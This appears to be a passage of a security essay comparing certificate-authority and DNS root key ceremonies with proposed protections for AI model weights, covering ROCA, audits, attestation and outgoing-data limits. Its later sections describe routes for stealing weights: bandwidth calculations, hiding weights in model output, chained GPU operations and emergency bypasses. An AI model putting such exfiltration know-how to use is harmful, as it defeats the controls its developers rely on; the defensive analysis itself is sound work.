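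HARICA decided to miss the deadline by months, for the first time, because many of its customers had keys inside physical devices, which are slow to replace. It set 31 October for the last revocation and planned to destroy the keys in early November, with its auditor watching. In November, Amiet and Nicoulin (2020), two researchers at the security company Kudelski, proposed a different remedy in *A Solution to the Dangerous Delegated Responder Certificate Problem*. They believed it would deal with the security risk as well as the time and expense.

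A witness to the destruction of a key can see an operator delete it from an HSM and from the backups on a list, but must trust that the list is complete. Destroying a key also doesn't undo signatures it has already made, so a dishonest holder could have signed status answers in advance. GlobalSign was therefore asking auditors whether they could also report that the keys had never signed status answers. HARICA's own logs, going back to the oldest of the certificates in 2018, showed that its status service had never used the affected keys.

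Sleevi pressed HARICA on where those logs came from. A CA's software logs the key uses that pass through it, while the HSM's own log should cover every use. This difference had also mattered to Fox-IT at DigiNotar, where the HSM had erased its logs. Without the HSM's log, a witness who arrives at the end of a key's life can confirm little about what happened to the key before then.

### Faults inside the hardware

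Participants in a key ceremony can see the commands they type and whatever the HSM displays, but not how it produces a key. Carlos Martinez Cagnazzo, an officer who took part in the El Segundo ceremony of summer 2024, described the initialisation of such devices as "highly proprietary", with few standards, which manufacturers apply inconsistently (Martinez Cagnazzo (2024), in *An Singular Anecdote about the DNS Root Zone Signing Ceremony*). That ceremony took eight hours because the participants had to set up four new HSMs. They could confirm that each step had finished as the script expected, but they relied on the manufacturer and the laboratories that certified the devices for what happened inside them.

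In October 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, with colleagues elsewhere, disclosed a flaw in how security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon generated RSA keys, the type that the DNS root uses. The flaw, known as ROCA, had been in chips with security certifications since at least 2012.

An RSA key starts from two large secret prime numbers, which should be random. Infineon's software, apparently to save time, built each prime p in the form

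p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes, and only k and a were random. This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been.

A small example shows how an outsider could spot a flawed key. If M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, a large random prime leaves one of 48 possible remainders when divided by M. The number 65537 leaves 17, and the powers of 17 leave only 12 remainders: 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. Every prime of Infineon's form therefore leaves one of these 12. Multiplying two numbers on the list gives a number whose remainder is also on the list (17 × 79 is 1,343, which leaves 83), so the same is true of the product of the two secret primes. An outsider can check this because that product is part of the public key. With M = 210, a sound key would also leave a remainder on the list about one time in four, but with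 the much larger M that the chips used this practically never happens.

The researchers estimated that recovering a 2,048-bit private key would cost at most $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. ROCA mostly affected identity cards, log-in tokens and laptop security chips, not the HSMs of CAs, so it shows only what could happen at a ceremony. But if a ceremony had used one of the faulty chips, the script, video and witnesses' signatures would not have revealed the flaw.

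Outsiders found ROCA from public keys, as they did the weak keys at eMudhra. The table compares these cases with the jammed safe.

| Fault | Could a witness in the room have noticed? | Who found it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing certificates with the extra power | Only with expert knowledge of the status standard | A browser engineer searching public databases | Up to seven years or more |
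| eMudhra's weak keys | Only by comparing the keys before and after the reload | An outside researcher with the public certificates | 17 months |
| Infineon's key generation | No | University researchers testing public keys | At least five years |
| Jammed safe at El Segundo | Yes | The people trying to open it | None |

For the three faults that lasted, it helped that the CA or device owner had published something strangers could test. Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to certificates. Ceremony organisers can apply it too, by publishing the new public key and having people in other organisations test it with their own software before it goes into service.

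### What auditors certify

Auditors are the only outsiders that industry rules bring into a CA's ceremony. When a CA creates a root key, the auditor must report an opinion on whether the CA followed its procedure and on the controls that protected the key's integrity and secrecy. The auditor does not have to prove that the key is strong or that certificates signed later will behave as the CA expects. A CA must also have a full audit every year.

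DigiNotar's management had formally asserted that it maintained effective controls to protect the integrity of its keys throughout their life. For the company's extended-validation certificates, which require closer checks on the customer's identity, outside auditors examined that assertion against WebTrust, the accounting profession's criteria for CAs. In July 2011 the intruder found a root key signing unattended on a networked server, which is hard to reconcile with the assertion.

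An audit on one date may well miss what a company does on another, and the public evidence does not show whether the auditors should have caught this. They may have checked the procedures but not the state of the HSM. A separate outside firm did worse that summer while looking for the effects of a known break-in. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, it missed the false Google certificate and defaced pages on DigiNotar's website. Dutch newspapers named an accounting firm as that outside firm, but the Storm Center saw little solid proof of that.

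The Dutch government had relied on such audits instead of checking DigiNotar itself. The Dutch Safety Board held that citizens must be able to trust the government to do everything it can to secure their communication with it, and by that standard accepting an auditor's certificate was not enough.

The root KSK is also audited every year, and IANA's *DNSSEC Information* provides the results as SOC 3 reports. A SOC 3 report is a short, public version of an accountant's opinion on whether an organisation's controls met general criteria such as security and availability. It leaves out the individual tests and their results.

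The audit for the year to November 2020 found no exceptions, although that year included the staff-only ceremony and the drilling of the safe. ICANN had changed its rules in April to permit the staff-only ceremony, so holding it did not break them. An auditor checks whether the organisation did what it said it would do, and ICANN writes and revises the description of its own controls. It issued new versions of its public practice statement in November 2020 and April 2025 (IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020) and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025)).

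Sleevi made a related point when HARICA offered to obtain an auditor's letter about its logs, writing that "it is not the auditor's opinion that provides assurance". Outsiders need to know the facts on which the auditor based that opinion, and Sleevi wanted a report that described the controls in detail. The kind of European audit HARICA used had no format for such a report. Outsiders can check more for the root KSK, because anyone who doubts the accountant can read the annotated scripts.

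An audit is still useful because an accountant can check records that are too private to broadcast, such as access lists, staff background checks and alarm records. But it shouldn't count as a second check on the cryptography.

### Who chooses the witnesses

A witness is more valuable when the organisation being watched has no power over them. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its IANA subsidiary or Verisign can become a crypto officer. The seven current officers at Culpeper come from seven countries. They have their own reputations to protect, and some have published signed accounts of what they checked.

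The officers' independence has limits. ICANN runs the selection and the background checks, and Filip's slides list travel support from ICANN. The officers also come from the fairly small group of people who run domain registries, address registries and DNS software, and many of them deal with ICANN in their ordinary work. These ties might make them slower to object publicly when they are only vaguely uneasy, though they wouldn't necessarily keep quiet about a deposit box that had been forced open.

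The outside witnesses at root key ceremonies are chosen for their integrity and their understanding of the DNS, so they are well placed to notice something odd about the keys. Most of them presumably know no more than other engineers about safe locks, the seals on bags or the inside of an HSM.

Remote witnesses can check even less. Martinez Cagnazzo recalled receiving a courier envelope for the deposit-box key during the pandemic, with a sheet of numbers to check during a ceremony held by video call. Checking a number can show that a bag is the right one, but not whether someone has cut it open along a seam the camera doesn't reach.

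### Are ceremonies theatre?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the retina scanners and tamper-evident bags at the DNS root key ceremony are there for show. In April 2025, a small group travelled to Virginia to watch a laptop sign a few files. IANA had allowed four hours for the ceremony, and the three signing logs begin within ten minutes of one another, nearly two hours after the scheduled start. The PIN on the activation cards is public, and in an emergency the staff could drill open the officers' boxes and hold the ceremony without the officers.

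Martinez Cagnazzo (2023) concedes in *A Theatrical Plot and a Secret Key* that the ceremony "borders on the theatrical", but says its main goal is to make the process transparent. On this view, the ceremony produces both signatures and evidence that the key was where it should have been and that people signed with it only what the script contained. A quick private signing would produce no such evidence.

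The reply is a good one for the root KSK, because ICANN has to satisfy governments, companies and network operators worldwide, who have little reason to trust a Californian non-profit with a key they all depend on. Most of them will never look at the footage, but they can ask someone they trust to do so. Martinez Cagnazzo overstates the officers' role in writing that the HSM cannot work without them, since ICANN's emergency procedure allows it to be used in their absence. The evidence supports the more modest claim that their presence makes it difficult to use the key secretly.

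Filming a key ceremony gives the public less assurance when the CA keeps the recording private. The only audience is one auditor, whom the CA pays, and the public gets only that auditor's opinion. The script may still prevent slips, and the recording may help after an accident.

Formality also has drawbacks, as eMudhra's extra rehearsal step showed. If a step adds no protection and produces no usable evidence, removing it would probably make the ceremony safer.

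### Sixty-three ceremonies without known misconduct

By IANA's numbering, the ceremony of 12 November 2026 was the 63rd since 2010. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the KSK at any of these ceremonies, but the lack of known misuse is only weak evidence that the controls work.

Suppose that misconduct occurs at any given ceremony with probability p, and that somebody notices it with probability d. The chance of 63 ceremonies with nothing detected is

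(1 − p × d)⁶³

The chance of a clean record falls to 5% when p × d is about 0.046, where p is the chance of misconduct at a ceremony and d is the chance that witnesses catch it. If witnesses caught every case, the clean record would be good evidence that misconduct happens at fewer than about one ceremony in 22, or less than once every five years. If they caught only one case in five, the same record would be compatible with misconduct at nearly one ceremony in four, or about once a year. Nobody knows what share of cases witnesses catch. Even with perfect detection, confirming ICANN's target of one in a million this way would take about three million clean ceremonies, or some 750,000 years at the present rate.

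It is implausible that misconduct occurs at a root ceremony once a year, because many people would have to cooperate and get past the locks, and they would have no obvious motive when attackers can get false certificates more easily from a careless CA. The clean record adds little to these reasons.

The record is also weaker evidence for two other reasons. Someone who wanted to use the KSK secretly would avoid the quarterly ceremony, when officers, cameras and a live audience are present, so misconduct is more likely between ceremonies. The DNS also has no equivalent of Certificate Transparency in general use, so a thief who signed a false set of root keys and showed it only to a few victims would leave nothing in a public log.

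A ceremony might deter misconduct, detect errors and misconduct, or give the public grounds for confidence, and it helps to consider these separately.

There is hardly any data on deterrence, because people who decide against a theft do not report it. The quorum and the cameras must deter some people, but the known attackers had easier routes.

The best evidence concerns detection, and it is mixed. Participants notice and record when a lock sticks, a different person fills a role or a step departs from the script. They have a poor record of catching mistakes in the design, as in 2020, or in the software or hardware, as at eMudhra and Infineon. There has been no public test of whether they would detect a skilled insider.

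The value of public confidence depends on whether outsiders have good reasons for it. The root ceremonies provide many, including the published scripts, the officers' statements and the prompt notice about the jammed safe. But people can also be confident without good reason. A smooth broadcast reassures viewers whether or not the HSM generates good keys, and DigiNotar's customers trusted the company until the end of August 2011.

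ICANN would learn more about detection from planting errors than from another decade of clean ceremonies. Staff could, for instance, put a dummy card in a bag whose number does not match the record, and see whether anyone objects before the ceremony continues. If the officers missed three of ten such errors, ICANN would have its first rough estimate of d. It could run the test at a rehearsal with spare equipment, though people tend to be more alert when they suspect a test. A real ceremony would be more realistic, but the officers would have to agree in advance to the possibility, and ICANN would have to explain afterwards to people watching for tampering that it had planted the error.

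## What does the record predict for AI model weights kept under key ceremonies?

No AI laboratory appears to have published a key ceremony for the keys that encrypt its model weights. Laboratories may hold ceremonies in private, since they keep much of their security secret. The controls they publish are mostly two-person approval, limits on outgoing data, and encryption. Key ceremonies for weights therefore have no public track record, but the incidents at CAs and ICANN are detailed enough to support predictions that could be tested against a laboratory's first few years of ceremonies.

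### What laboratories do now

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists weight security as a feature of 11 developers' policies. Most of the public detail comes from *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic employees who need access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, a control it described as preliminary.

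The approval rule works like a quorum of two, but Anthropic mentions no script or outside witness. It also did not design these protections to stop attacks by states, or by insiders who have or can request access to systems that process weights.

ICANN's assumption that 5% of trusted people are dishonest shows why such insiders are hard to stop. Suppose that any of ten colleagues could approve a request. The chance that a given employee is dishonest and has at least one dishonest colleague among the ten is

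0.05 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 0.02

or 1 in 50. The same simple model gave the root KSK odds of between 1 in 810,000 and 1 in 43 million, depending on how many staff the conspirators could choose from. The ten colleagues are an invented figure, and Anthropic's rule mainly guards against an attacker who has taken over one employee's account, for which a second person is a good defence.

OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and keeps detailed logs, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. In August 2026 it was adding stronger encryption and protection for weights while developing its Astra model. It could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was "critical" under its own policy (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

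Confidential computing partly protects the weights while the model is running. The processor keeps a program and its data in memory that the machine's own operating system cannot read, and it can send a signed report of the software it is running, called remote attestation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks confidential computing fourth in importance and warns that running a model inside a protected area is not enough, because prompts, weights and outputs need protection at every stage. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposes keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU whose identity has been verified.

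Some laboratories are also experimenting with isolation. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built a prototype environment cut off from outside networks, mainly to measure how much it slowed people down, and had not focused on the matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments soon, though in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

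Everyday practice may lag behind these plans. A co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on protecting AI systems from states, said in the 2025 talk *Security* that laboratories sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware.

### What the security levels require

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels according to the attackers a laboratory could withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5.

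Laboratories' policies mostly aim lower than RAND's level 5. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind sets a level it calls 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to RAND's level 2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Anthropic's 2026 policy presents level 4 as an industry-wide recommendation, on the grounds that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections.

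*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for Security Level 5. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Its goal is for laboratories to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get there.

Under the draft, weights would stay in enclaves, each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, and hardware would cap the flow of data out of it. Staff would have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media.

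The draft requires two authorised people, one of them from the highest of five clearance levels, for operations on the most important weights and on the keys that protect them. A laboratory could enforce this by splitting a secret between the two people or by using approval software. The rule is the closest published requirement to a key ceremony, but each organisation sets its own procedure.

The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video calls in secure rooms. ICANN's ceremonies depend on all three, so a laboratory that wanted to copy those ceremonies would have to hold them outside the rooms where the weights are. That is practical for an offline key but not for the servers.

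### A possible design

A laboratory could combine these controls with a ceremony as follows:

1. The laboratory encrypts each model's weights with a random 256-bit working key.
2. An online wrapping key, active all day in HSMs connected to the serving network, encrypts the working keys.
3. An offline wrapping key, in HSMs locked in safes at two sites, encrypts backups of the online one. The same HSMs hold a signing key.
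4. In a quarterly ceremony with outside witnesses, staff use the offline HSMs to create the next online wrapping key and sign a list of the software allowed to receive working keys.
5. A release service checks every server that asks for a working key and gives it one only if the server is running software on the list.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a check like the one in the fifth step. It is part of the Weight Custody Manifest, OPAQUE's draft standard for weights that leave their developer's servers. The server first requests a single-use challenge. Its processor, and its GPU if the policy requires it, then sign a report containing the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a transport key made for that launch. The release service checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether those certificates have been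 revoked, and whether the report is fresh. If these checks pass, it encrypts the working key so that only that server can read it. On NVIDIA's recent chips, the GPU also withholds its session keys until the check has succeeded, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

The certificates in this check come from the chip's manufacturer, so the manufacturer acts as a CA for the laboratory. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, the release service will accept reports forged with it, just as browsers accepted DigiNotar's false certificates. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature does not show whether the key was authorised or extracted. Even if the laboratory runs an excellent ceremony of its own, it still depends on how the manufacturer guards its keys.

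| Part of the design | Closest counterpart | Similarity | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline wrapping key and signing key | Root KSK | Stay in safes between quarterly ceremonies | An old wrapping key can still open old backups |
| Online wrapping key | Root ZSK | In use every day for a quarter, after a ceremony approves it | The ZSK signs public data, while this key opens secret data |
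| Release service | CA's issuing key | Answers requests automatically at any hour | CAs publish most certificates, but nobody outside sees the releases |
| Weights in a GPU's memory | Private key in an ordinary file | Anyone who can read them can copy them | They are much larger |

The last row is the biggest weakness. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that current confidential computing controls who may read a GPU's memory but does not encrypt its contents, because decrypting the weights each time the model used them would be too slow. Someone who got past the access control could read the weights unencrypted. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that physical attacks are a particular concern, since these systems are built to resist hostile software, not someone with physical access to the chip. Speed is a smaller obstacle. The same survey reports that encrypting data between processor and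 GPU slows a small model by under 7% and a larger one almost not at all.

### Thirty-two bytes and a terabyte

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, which a person could write on one line of a notebook. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a terabyte (10¹² bytes), about 31 billion times as large. Limits on outgoing data therefore help protect weights but not keys. The table shows how long a thief would need to copy the whole model if nothing else used the connection.

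| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

Even at the lowest limit, sending out a 32-byte key would take less than a millisecond. A thief who accepted a slightly worse model could store each parameter in half a byte, which would halve the times in the table.

A laboratory can choose its limit by deciding how long it might take to notice a thief. DigiNotar found its intruder 32 days after the first web server fell. To make copying a terabyte take that long, the limit would have to be

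10¹² bytes ÷ (32 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 362,000 bytes per second

or about 2.9 megabits per second. If the laboratory relied on inspections as far apart as the longest recent gap at ICANN's Culpeper site, 196 days, the limit would be under half a megabit.

Such limits suit an enclave that only researchers use, but a public service sends out far more data. If a million users each receive 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each, the service sends out a terabyte every 83 minutes. The thief would have to disguise the weights as answers, which is harder than copying a file, but that much output has plenty of room for them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest processing outputs inside the enclave first, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning.

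A laboratory that encrypts its weights and then treats the encrypted file as harmless has replaced a terabyte-sized secret with a 32-byte one, the working key. If several cloud companies hold copies of that file, a thief needs only the key. The limits on outgoing data should therefore apply to encrypted weights as well.

Model weights and the root KSK differ almost as much in how often they are used as in size. Four ceremonies of four and a half hours each take 18 hours a year, and the root KSK is active for only part of that time. Model servers run around the clock. If a laboratory ran 10,000 copies of a model and restarted each once a week, the release service would handle 520,000 requests a year, about one a minute. If two people each spent a minute on every request, they would need a combined 47 hours a day, so software has to decide whether to approve each request.

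Stolen weights also can't be disabled the way signing keys can. Mozilla could disable eMudhra's weak keys within hours because a forged signature is useless unless other people's software accepts it, but stolen weights work without anyone's acceptance. They don't expire either, though newer models eventually make them less valuable.

Replacing a wrapping key also achieves less than replacing a signing key. A thief gains nothing from an old KSK once resolvers no longer trust it, but an old wrapping key still opens any backup that someone copied while the key was in use. The laboratory therefore has to destroy the old key or guard it for as long as the model matters.

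### Theft through the front door

People who steal weights from a laboratory with this design will probably use the release service, a running server or an employee's account rather than attack the key ceremony. DigiNotar's intruder could sign certificates because the company kept its keys active to issue revocation lists automatically, and Comodo's intruder used a reseller's account. The online wrapping key would also have to stay active, because servers need it whenever they restart, including at night.

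A fair test of the prediction would be the first five publicly documented thefts from laboratories that hold key ceremonies for model weights. The prediction would fail if two or more involved the ceremony or the offline keys. That could happen because the attackers are different. People who want false certificates can attack the most careless of many CAs, but a state that wants a particular model has to get past the defences of the laboratory that holds it. The test would miss thefts that never became public.

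Partners are the most likely weak point. Symantec lost browser makers' trust partly through companies that approved certificates on its behalf, and CNNIC relied on a contract alone to limit how MCS used an issuing certificate. Pogorelec describes the same problem with weights, since the developer has no technical way to enforce its contract once they leave its data centre. The Weight Custody Manifest is an attempt to provide one.

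Cloud companies already host much of the model weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, including those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but probably could not. The post includes a note from Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, adds that Anthropic uses three makes of chip, that Google's did not yet support confidential computing, and that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data centre they run in. Other controls have also lapsed on systems that outsiders use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors working without a safeguard, though that case did not involve weights.

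### After a breach

A laboratory that loses control of its servers will not know what the thief took unless it keeps records elsewhere. At DigiNotar, investigators could rule out misuse only for keys whose smart card had been in a vault, because the intruder had controlled the servers that stored the logs.

The design would let the release service log every decision on a separate machine through a one-way connection, including the time, the server, the software measurement and the model. Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper-evident logs of attestation checks, and Anthropic plans to have comprehensive, centralised records of its critical AI development by January 2027. Centralised records are easier to search, but they give an intruder a single target unless the laboratory keeps a copy out of reach.

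An outside auditor could test this without waiting for a breach. The auditor picks a day several months back and asks which servers received the working key for a given model. The laboratory answers once from the separate record and once from the servers' own logs. Many laboratories would probably fail this test the first time, because the lists would have gaps or disagree.

Even a perfect list of key releases would prove less than DigiNotar's card in the vault did. If a server received a working key legitimately, the list shows that the weights were on that server, but not whether somebody copied them afterwards. The laboratory needs records of outgoing data to find that out. The list is still valuable because the laboratory can use it to rule out the models whose keys the service never released during the intrusion.

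### Approving the wrong software

Sooner or later a ceremony will approve serving software with a serious flaw, even though everyone present follows the script. The same kind of failure happened at eMudhra and at the CAs that signed issuing certificates with an unintended power.

Remote attestation doesn't solve this. It can show that a server runs the version on the list, and the witnesses can check that the list contains the version named in the script, but neither check shows whether that version is safe. Thiergart and colleagues describe a flaw that would be especially hard to see in a ceremony, in which a compromised host moves the weights out by combining several permitted GPU operations that can each be harmless on their own. Their draft proposes approving whole sequences of operations, or merging operations into larger units that reviewers can check.

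The Weight Custody Manifest is a small example of how a successful test can mislead. Anyone can run its public suite of 91 checks, but they use synthetic evidence and skip GPU verification, so they confirm that the code's logic works but don't test any particular machine. OPAQUE did run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100, but a developer would have to repeat that test on its own machines.

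If a laboratory approves serving software at least once a quarter, it will probably have to withdraw an approval within two years because of a flaw that was present at the ceremony. The flaw will be found by someone reviewing or attacking the code rather than by a witness. Outsiders can check this prediction only if laboratories publish their withdrawals. The prediction is based on a period when people reviewed most of this work by hand. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, and better automated review could catch many flaws before a ceremony.

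### Equipment and emergencies

The most common serious problem at the ceremonies themselves is likely to be equipment that fails or goes out of production. Equipment problems caused two of the three major disruptions at the DNS root, the jammed safe and the discontinued HSMs, and the pandemic caused the third. Three cases are weak evidence, and minor exceptions such as a substitute administrator would outnumber equipment faults in any complete count. An AI lab could test this prediction by publishing the cause of every postponed or abandoned ceremony.

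AI hardware adds more opportunities for failure. A laboratory would depend on its HSMs and on the attestation features of every make of chip that runs its models. Developers also adopt new chips much more often than ICANN replaces HSMs. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop, so a laboratory has to ask manufacturers for them long before it needs them.

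Discontinued hardware should hurt a laboratory far less than it hurt ICANN, which had to wait for resolvers around the world to adopt a new key. If a laboratory's HSMs were discontinued, it could buy another brand, create a new wrapping key and encrypt the weights again, and only its own machines would need updating. This requires at least one trusted copy of the weights that is still readable, so the main danger is a power failure that stops every server while the HSMs are out of order. A laboratory could check its exposure once a year by restoring one model from backups alone, on machines that have never held the weights.

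In emergencies, staff will also end up holding the outsiders' keys. This happened at ICANN in April 2020, even though the existing signatures were valid for another 11 weeks. If a laboratory's online wrapping key expired before the next ceremony, its servers could not restart, and customers would notice within hours. Managers would face heavy pressure to let staff use the outsiders' credentials or extend the old key.

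The laboratory can reduce the pressure by letting each online key overlap with its successor for a month or more, as ICANN does with its signatures. It could also choose outside officers who live near the site, though this would make collusion a little easier. It should decide in advance who may declare an emergency and which outsiders will inspect the equipment afterwards.

Bypasses are a normal part of running such controls. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its next steps. The prediction is that any laboratory holding key ceremonies with outside officers will hold at least one without them in its first five years. An annual count of ceremonies held without the officers, confirmed by the officers themselves, would test this. The evidence comes from a single pandemic, so several years without such a ceremony would not be very surprising.

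### What outsiders could check

Outside witnesses will improve security only if the laboratory publishes something that outsiders can test. Outsiders caught the mistakes in CAs' ceremonies by examining the public certificates, but a weight ceremony would produce keys that no outsider may see.

A laboratory could still publish a hash of each approved version of its serving software in an append-only log like those of Certificate Transparency, along with the number of copies of the offline key and the number of releases each month. Witnesses could then confirm that the published hash matched the one they had seen, and two people in different countries could check that they were seeing the same log.

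Anthropic has built a prototype for "inference verification" that runs on live traffic and checks that a model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. To support it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signatures have already exposed one rare and harmless fault. The prototype is currently an internal tool, but if outsiders could run a similar check, they could tell whether the model they were using was the one a ceremony had approved.

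The test would be whether anyone outside the laboratory uses the published material to report an error within three years of the first published ceremony. If nobody can attempt that, the witnesses' signatures add very little. Publishing details can help attackers, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting its roadmap, but hashes and counts reveal much less than procedures do.

A public log like Certificate Transparency would not expose a theft of model weights. Certificate Transparency works because an attacker has to show a false certificate to a browser, but a thief can run a stolen model on private machines without showing it to anyone.

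### When a ceremony is worth the trouble

Ceremonies are most justified for acts that are rare and hard to undo, such as creating or copying the offline wrapping key, allowing a new data centre or partner to receive working keys, and changing which software may read the weights. Each of these can expose every model at once, and each happens seldom enough for several people to read a script properly. Two people can easily approve a request on a screen out of habit, whereas a scheduled session makes people prepare, and an outside expert may read the draft script and notice a mistake.

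Destroying keys also belongs on the list. When a laboratory retires a model, it can make every encrypted backup unreadable by destroying the working key and any wrapping keys that could recover it. The witnesses would face the same limits as when a CA destroys an issuing key. Destroying the keys also does not affect any copy that a server has already decrypted.

Cost is a weak objection to key ceremonies for model weights. A signing at the DNS root needs at least nine people for about four and a half hours, or roughly 40 hours of work, not counting preparation and travel. Even a weekly ceremony would take about 2,100 hours a year, around one full-time job.

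Delay is a stronger objection to key ceremonies. Laboratories often change their serving software, sometimes to close security holes that attackers may already know about. If these changes had to wait for a ceremony planned weeks ahead, the holes would stay open, or the laboratory would use its emergency route so often that the route became normal. The ceremony could instead authorise an online key that approves routine updates, but that key would be as exposed as a CA's issuing key, and an intruder who could use it could approve updates without a ceremony.

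Laboratories accept delay when they think the danger is great enough. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a stage of training, while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. But security staff are scarce, and time they spend on one control is time they can't spend on another. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed its target for the isolation prototype from May to September because it thought its security staff would do more good making broad improvements to its existing systems.

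The most serious objection to key ceremonies is that they can give false assurance, because the ceremony is the part of the system that visitors see. DigiNotar kept its servers in a guarded room, but an intruder reached them over the network. A laboratory could likewise invite witnesses to a flawless ceremony around an offline HSM while thousands of servers hold the weights in readable form and a partner's staff can log in to some of them. Directors or regulators who had watched the ceremony might ask fewer questions about those servers.

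A laboratory that can do only some of this work now should start with limits on outgoing data and a separate record of key releases, because these cover the servers, where theft is most likely. Ceremonies for the offline key are cheap enough to add soon afterwards. The laboratory should have the script and the inventory of copies in place on the day it creates that key, since nobody can later reconstruct who had access to the key.
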